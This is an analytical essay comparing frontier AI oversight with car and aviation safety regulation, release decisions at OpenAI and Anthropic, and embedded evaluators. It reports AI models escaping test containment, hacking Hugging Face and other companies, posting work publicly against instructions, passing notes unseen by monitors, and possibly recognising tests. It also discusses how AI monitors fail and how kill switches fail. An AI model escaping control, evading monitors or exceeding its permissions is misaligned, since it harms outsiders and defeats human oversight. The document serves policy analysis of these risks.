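States decide whether the cars may operate, and their requirements differ widely. California's 2026 rules come closest to licensing, requiring permits for each stage, minimum test mileages and a safety case. A 2025 Texas law requires commercial driverless services to get state authorisation, but that authorisation is based largely on the company's own statements. Arizona's 2021 law requires a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police and emergency services.

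Waymo gathers most of the evidence for its own safety case, even in California, but the DMV there can refuse permission, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways. That decision applies only in California. A company that California turns down can still try Texas or Arizona, so the strictest state protects mainly its own residents.

### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

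The FAA has used private engineers to check aircraft designs for decades. Until 2009, it appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they reported to the FAA. Organization Designation Authorization replaced this arrangement, letting Boeing choose the engineers and having them report to Boeing managers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA employees oversaw it.

Boeing called these employees authorised representatives. They can refuse to approve a design, but refusing may delay their colleagues' project, and Boeing sets their salaries. In November 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey does not show how many gave in to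 the pressure, or whether any of them worked on MCAS.

The committee's better evidence is that at least four representatives knew about the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS and none of them told the FAA. The FAA had also delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX by late 2016. It could still have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing's employees to report any reason to do so.

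Using only government staff would not have solved everything. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists, including one about how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive if an engine broke apart. In that case, publicly paid specialists had gathered the evidence, but the managers who had the power to refuse Boeing did not do so.

### The case for delegation

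Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. At that rate, the $20 billion that the MAX grounding cost Boeing would have paid for about eleven years of checking every manufacturer, so the expense is not an overwhelming objection. It would be harder to find 10,000 people who understand new aircraft as well as the engineers who design them, particularly since Boeing could pay the best of them more.

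Delegation also has a good record. In the ten years before that hearing, U.S. airlines made more than 90 million flights, and one passenger died in an accident. A committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and the FAA should keep it.

The safety record is strong evidence that a very safe system can include delegation, but weaker evidence that delegation makes the system safe, because airlines, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed. The record also leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines.

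Delegating safety checks to the firm probably works best for routine questions. A Boeing engineer can check the strength of a seat against a published standard, and the FAA can repeat the test if it doubts the result. The FAA had more reason not to delegate the assessment of MCAS, because the system was new, the assessment relied on a guess about how pilots would behave, and that guess affected how much training Boeing's customers would have to buy.

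### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, addressed several of these weaknesses. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA has to examine a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates the approval of a critical design feature. Although the FAA also approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit and can fine managers who interfere with them, companies such as Boeing still pay the members' salaries.

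In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. Managers could still do so, notably through pay and through the ranking that decides who loses their job in a downturn.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine was about a quarter of the profit on one MAX, based on the Moody's estimate. Two weeks later the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job the agency had taken over in 2019.

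The FAA seems to withhold approval for now more often. By the end of 2025 it had still not certified the MAX 7 or MAX 10, which Boeing had planned to deliver in 2019 and 2020, although a problem with the engines' anti-ice system caused part of the delay.

A company can also lobby to change a safety rule. The 2020 law gave Boeing two years to finish certifying these MAX variants before any new airliner would need a modern crew-alerting system, which Boeing had avoided fitting to the original MAX. Boeing missed the deadline and lobbied for relief. In December 2022 Congress lifted the requirement for the variants in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. That may have been a sensible compromise, since pilots who switch between variants benefit from similar cockpits, but the same argument for similarity had shaped the original MAX.

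### The White House Accord

Frontier AI companies have had even less outside checking than carmakers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up government testing of new models before release. Fear of a rival can evidently shorten a government's tests as well as a company's. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review, and that the signed version allowed 30 after the industry objected. Trump had put off signing the earlier version because, he told reporters, he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

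Participation in this testing is voluntary for companies, according to Newsday. Outsiders also cannot tell how demanding the testing is. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration was sharing the details only with a select group of companies.

On September 29, 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

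- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

All four layers answer to the company. The auditor can report that a control has failed, and the board committee is supposed to act, but nobody outside the company can stop a release. Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and in his model it does not slow the race. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

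The Accord at first had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

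Each company will write the standards its auditor applies, and on this timetable it can hire the auditor a month before those standards exist. The commitment on board oversight is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January.

The task force may eventually ask for more. It has told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could stop one company from undercutting the others if it had the power to punish its members.

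### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model for its work. A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it does this work, but the argument about timing holds anyway.

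Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. They have company equipment, desks and internal tools. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require some redactions.

This improves on the earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those terms, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. They saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and their conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed their work.

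More access also meant there was more to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern when developers are competing, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, which they might otherwise have checked against the evidence, and METR itself thought much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

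METR disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this disagreement but could not make Anthropic accept it.

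In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

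The objection about authority is correct. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the main difference is that a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The objection about independence is less decisive. METR raises money from donors and has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than an auditor hired by the company. It also contradicted Anthropic in public. A company that threw out its evaluators after a bad report would at least attract attention, although that may not deter it if billions of dollars depend on the release.

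OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors in November. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine the company's attempts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

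Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that these terms do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. An evaluator with a fixed scope and a six-week stay can answer the questions it planned to ask, but is less likely to discover something nobody thought to ask about. Uber's software, for example, left emergency braking to an operator whose attention the company rarely checked.

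More access will not help much if the company ignores the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions. Neither METR at Anthropic nor the four assessors at OpenAI can stop a release.

### Powers to block a model

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

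The proposals differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model could stay unreleased while the regulator was undecided. If the regulator only has the power to block a release, the company can release the model unless the regulator acts. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes a power to block but sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for the regulator to explain why a particular model had failed.

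Suppose tests leave a one in three chance that a model is dangerous. A regulator that blocks models only when the evidence makes danger more likely than not would allow it. If the developer instead had to show that the chance was below one in 100, the regulator would reject the model on the same tests. Tests are often this inconclusive when failures are rare.

An approval rule has drawbacks too. It would delay safe and useful models along with dangerous ones, and the evidence from drug approvals suggests that officials with a deadline would sometimes rush. A new regulator would also face Owens's problem, because experts do not agree on how to measure the danger of a frontier model. It would probably have to hire from the companies it regulated, or depend on them for evidence as the FAA depended on Boeing.

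The SAFE AI Act would deal with part of this by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would have the access that METR has at Anthropic, but a developer could not dismiss them, and a regulator could act on their findings. The act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

This would matter most before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before a rule that applied only to releases would have required anyone's approval. A developer that failed to get approval under such a rule could also keep using the model for its own research, including on the next model. The SAFE AI Act could cover that use, though probably not in its first 18 months.

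## How frontier AI companies decide when to release

No American law yet requires frontier AI companies to get approval before releasing a new model, so each company decides for itself when a model is ready. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

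### From training to release

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment it tries to seal off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that the model may not have finished its safety training, so the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

In internal deployment, OpenAI's staff use a model for their ordinary work. The model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before giving it this access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. For example, the company checks whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions, and replays records of earlier programming work to see what the model does. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released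 in September 2026, had to pass such a test before staff could use it.

More tests follow before public release, including automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff were using the model.

Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone asked it to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

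That document also reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking skill. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would still have a 59% chance that at least one worked, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to block dangerous requests, and looks for suspicious accounts afterwards.

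To test alignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the 3/f rule for testing without failures, 100 tests without an attempt would rule out only rates above 3%. A model with that record could still make thousands of attempts over hundreds of thousands of hard tasks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The managers who weigh the test results are therefore also responsible for the company's income.

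### What a month's delay costs

A pause in training leaves expensive computers idle. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. That is about $3.8 billion a day. A company responsible for a tenth of that spending would spend more than $5 billion during a two-week pause.

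The pause would waste only part of that money, because the company could keep serving customers and might use some of the idle computers to do so. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It may therefore have been able to use any capacity that a pause freed.

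Safeguards cost money even when they don't halt any work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. If that work costs a company $1 billion a month, monitoring adds about $200 million. Removing it would save that money immediately, while any resulting harm might not appear for months, if ever.

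Withholding a model from staff has a lower direct cost. Suppose a company pays 2,000 engineers and researchers an average of $1 million a year, and a new model lets them do 20% more work. Keeping it from them for a month would cost about $33 million. But the model may also help build its successor. OpenAI said in September that it had created an "automated research intern" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If a month of such help would bring the next model forward by a week, withholding the current model for that month would also lose the company a week of the next model's sales.

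Those sales matter most at the public release. If the same company takes in $5 billion a month and a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of delay would cost it $500 million in revenue, or about $115 million a week.

The stock market may matter more than either figure. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars and need steadily better models to justify those prices. If investors marked down a $2 trillion company by 1% because a rival's model looked better, its owners would lose $20 billion on paper, equal to 40 months of the lost revenue in the example. A high valuation also gives the company more to lose from a serious accident. In the stopping model, it raises both V and L, so it could make the company hurry or take more care, depending on which its managers think about more often.

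### Risk before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced to measure the full danger. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved.

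Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told her that models inside the companies have often had little safety testing, and that the results companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they use the models.

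A self-driving car in a simulator cannot hit anyone, but an AI agent under test runs on real computers. Only the safeguards that isolate the test protect outsiders, and a model that is good at hacking is also good at finding gaps in them. For such a model, every stage of testing may put someone in danger.

Staff use carries different risks. A model with access to source code could damage it or copy it to the wrong place, and OpenAI's products and customers depend on that code. A model that helps to train its successor could also pass on an unnoticed fault. OpenAI paused staff access to one new model after incidents during use. In one internal test, before any customer could use the model, it got around its restrictions and posted its work on a public website, although it had been told to share it only inside the company. The damage was small.

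Company rules were slow to cover the internal use of models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 applied to models after external release and only "in some cases" to internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, ran a survey called *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). Respondents reported that some outside safety tests took place before broad internal deployment and others after it. Testing after internal deployment can protect customers but not people the model might harm before the tests.

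After the July break-in, OpenAI isolated its research work more strictly and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which capable models use tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false, and otherwise had to pause the work.

On September 20 another research model got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, far longer than its August rule seems to allow. The company had improved its detection before it had a reliable way to stop a job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

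OpenAI has since moved the training of its most capable models offline, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. These teams found some before they could lead to another break-in. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system breaks down. The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to make the decision.

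### How long testing takes

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

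OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This could be true, and in the stopping model, a firm whose tests remove risk twice as fast should finish sooner and can still release a safer product. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and the comment about GPT-4 suggests that people also need time to find new ones.

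Recent dates suggest that safety testing takes weeks rather than days, at least for the most dangerous models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra and would expand its safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model to selected organisations on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the 27 days between, the company improved its defences, ran new hacking tests and had experts assess the model, on top of the tests that had raised the concern.

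Four weeks is still short compared with how long some problems go unnoticed. Gioino writes that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face, and that the company's monitoring had not flagged this. A four-week test with the same monitors would probably have missed it too. Better monitoring might have revealed the notes within days, so the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality without knowing what the testers could see.

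On August 18 OpenAI announced that its largest planned training run was on hold while it gathered evidence on alignment. It restarted the run ten days later, sooner than first seemed likely, after tightening its requirements. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether ten days were enough, because the company set the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

### When a rival goes ahead

Many companies' safety policies promise to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a promise is expensive to keep if competitors carry on, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have qualified theirs.

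OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

There is a reasonable argument for this, but it covers only misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience its customers. However, a rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a test.

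The condition about staying more protective is also weaker than it seems. Suppose three companies follow the same rule and a fourth releases a model with almost no safeguards. Each of the three could then lower its requirements to just above the fourth company's, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. The main obstacles are the public announcement and the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge the risk.

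In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

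This fits the race models fairly well, since a company that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger. But dropping the promise also gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to pause, and a rival that expected a pause would have had more time for its own tests. Each company is also a poor judge of whether it is leading, especially when others keep their best models private.

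In August Anthropic said its commitment to safe development had not changed and its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with its own models having hacked three companies in testing, when some of those guardrails were off. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

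Some critics think the companies could slow down more than they admit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. He said that staff who are uneasy about the work often keep doing it while they discuss whether they are "the good guys".

By September the heads of both companies were asking for a shared slowdown. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. On September 12 Amodei called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and for cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). OpenAI later proposed a series of shared thresholds. At each one, a developer would have to show that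 its safeguards worked before going further. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

Such a rule would also suit the companies commercially. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have often called for one thing in public and paid lobbyists to get the opposite. Both points are good reasons to read the details of any rule the companies propose. They do not show that the warnings are false, because a company that was sincerely worried about the danger and afraid of its rivals would ask for the same thing.

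### Whether restraint came before a warning

OpenAI has delayed or paused its work at least five times since the summer of 2025.

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model, summer 2025 | More safety tests | Before any reported harm |
| Training of its latest models, two weeks in summer 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | After harm to an outsider |
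| Astra's release, from August 7 to September 3 | Possible critical hacking ability | Before release, but a month after the break-in |
| Training and testing, September 20 to October 1 | A model reached the internet | After the escape |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Before release, but after both escapes |

OpenAI's 2025 delay is the clearest case of caution without a prior accident. The company was about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. In the terms of the widget factory example, waiting had option value because the company could not have undone the release.

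The delay of Astra was also a response to a test result, not to anything Astra had done. It may have been the first time a frontier company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Still, the break-in a month earlier probably made the company act sooner. The government was already worried, and in June it had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve customers one by one, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

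OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that staff could stop a product. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had voiced concerns and that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had to weigh the model's increased persistence in finishing tasks against its tendency to do things without permission. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to show a new model.

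The announcement also came eight days after the second escape and a day before AI executives met President Trump. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's caution that month to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the company's own security disclosures. Releasing a doubtful model under that much scrutiny would have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation, so its decisions in a quieter month would be a better test of its judgement.

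OpenAI's leaders have expressed their doubts publicly. Altman said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. People inside Boeing and Uber also had doubts before the crashes, but they expressed them in private emails.

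OpenAI had tests for deciding whether a model was ready for customers, and it twice delayed a release in 2026. It apparently had no equivalent test that could stop a training run, so both pauses in training followed an escape. On September 28 the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it would be difficult to make this documentation as rigorous as aviation's, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

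### Beside Tempe and the 737 MAX

Uber removed its second operator to get more test miles from the people it had. AI companies have removed human review more thoroughly, because people could not keep up with the work. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. If each agent took one action a minute and a person could check six actions a minute, OpenAI would have needed nearly 1,700 people to check every action.

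It uses other AI models instead, and expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Unlike the operator in Tempe, these monitors do not get bored. But they may not be an independent safety layer, because a monitor with similar training may miss the same things as the model it watches. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

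All three kinds of company still relied on people to catch failures the machines missed. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, and Uber's operator would have had two to four seconds. OpenAI's staff have half an hour, but they must work out what a model was trying to do from a long record of its reasoning and actions. If nearly all alerts are false, staff may also become quick to dismiss them. In September the person checking responded promptly, and the delay came afterwards.

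The Hugging Face break-in most closely resembles the Tempe crash in that both Uber and OpenAI had switched off safeguards. Volvo's City Safety system would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, but Uber had disabled it for technical reasons. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had turned them off to measure what the models could do. That was a legitimate reason, since nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability while it refuses to hack. The mistake was to rely on isolation alone once those safeguards were off.

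OpenAI's claim also shares a weakness with Uber's later test on the sensor data from Tempe. Each company checked its safeguards against an accident its engineers had already studied, and preventing a known accident is easier than preventing a new one.

Commercial promises seem to have been weaker in AI than in Boeing's case. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, it said it would eventually release the model, although it had not finished testing. But it gave no date, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have signed a contract like Boeing's with Southwest, under which an unfavourable result would cost Boeing $1 million per aircraft. The planned stock market listings may turn out to be a similar promise, made to investors instead of customers.

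In all three cases the developer held most of the evidence. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic see more than the FAA saw of MCAS, though they cannot stop a release. OpenAI also lets any employee propose that it disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. A Boeing engineer who knew about the slow simulator response had no such process. The company still makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' policies, notes that new laws increasingly treat these policies, which the companies write themselves, as a way to hold them accountable.

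### Where the comparison breaks down

The car in Tempe could hurt only people along its route, so Arizona's weak rules endangered mostly people in Arizona. A model with internet access can reach computers in any country, and so can the people who misuse it. Equally weak rules on AI in one country could therefore endanger people in every other country, and the government that supervises the developer may be protecting only a small share of those at risk.

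AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing sold the MAX for years with the same MCAS, whereas OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had called its most aligned model to date. A later version can evidently be worse in ways that matter, so good results for one version are weak evidence about the next. Companies that update their models every few weeks cannot spend six months testing each one, and may have to test the changes instead.

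An AI model that runs on the developer's computers is easier to withdraw than an aircraft. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX left hundreds of aircraft parked around the world for 20 months, but OpenAI could switch off a faulty model in minutes and let customers return to the previous one. This makes an early release more defensible when the likely failures are small and visible. Withdrawal does not help if the model has already broken into somebody's systems, and a developer cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

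A language model may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software for its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. When Astra made no attempt to cheat in OpenAI's tests, it may have been keeping to its limits, or it may have recognised that the opportunity was too convenient to be real. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations. Records of ordinary work, like those OpenAI replays before internal deployment, are probably better evidence, because a model is less likely to recognise them as a test.

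Delaying an AI release can also harm other people more than delay does in the transport cases. Airlines could keep flying the older 737 while they waited for the MAX. OpenAI argues that AI now gives people who defend computer systems a brief advantage, which would shrink if they got the tools late. With Astra, it gave the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow. A staged release provides some of the benefit early without giving attackers the same help, which weakens the case for releasing everything at once.

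The hardest objection to delaying a release is that a less careful rival may get there first. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because China would not. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a less careful rival's has a 3% chance, only the winner of the race releases its model, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 2%. If a delay raises the rival's chance of winning to 60%, the careful company has to halve its model's risk to 0.5% to keep the overall risk at 2%. If the delay raises the rival's chance only to 51%, reducing the model's risk to 0.95% is enough.

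The argument therefore depends on how much a short delay changes the outcome, and Bessent gave no estimate. OpenAI held Astra back for four weeks, and people still greeted it as a generational leap. Both companies usually release their models anyway. A delay by one then leaves the danger from the rival's model much the same, so any risk that the extra testing removes is a gain.
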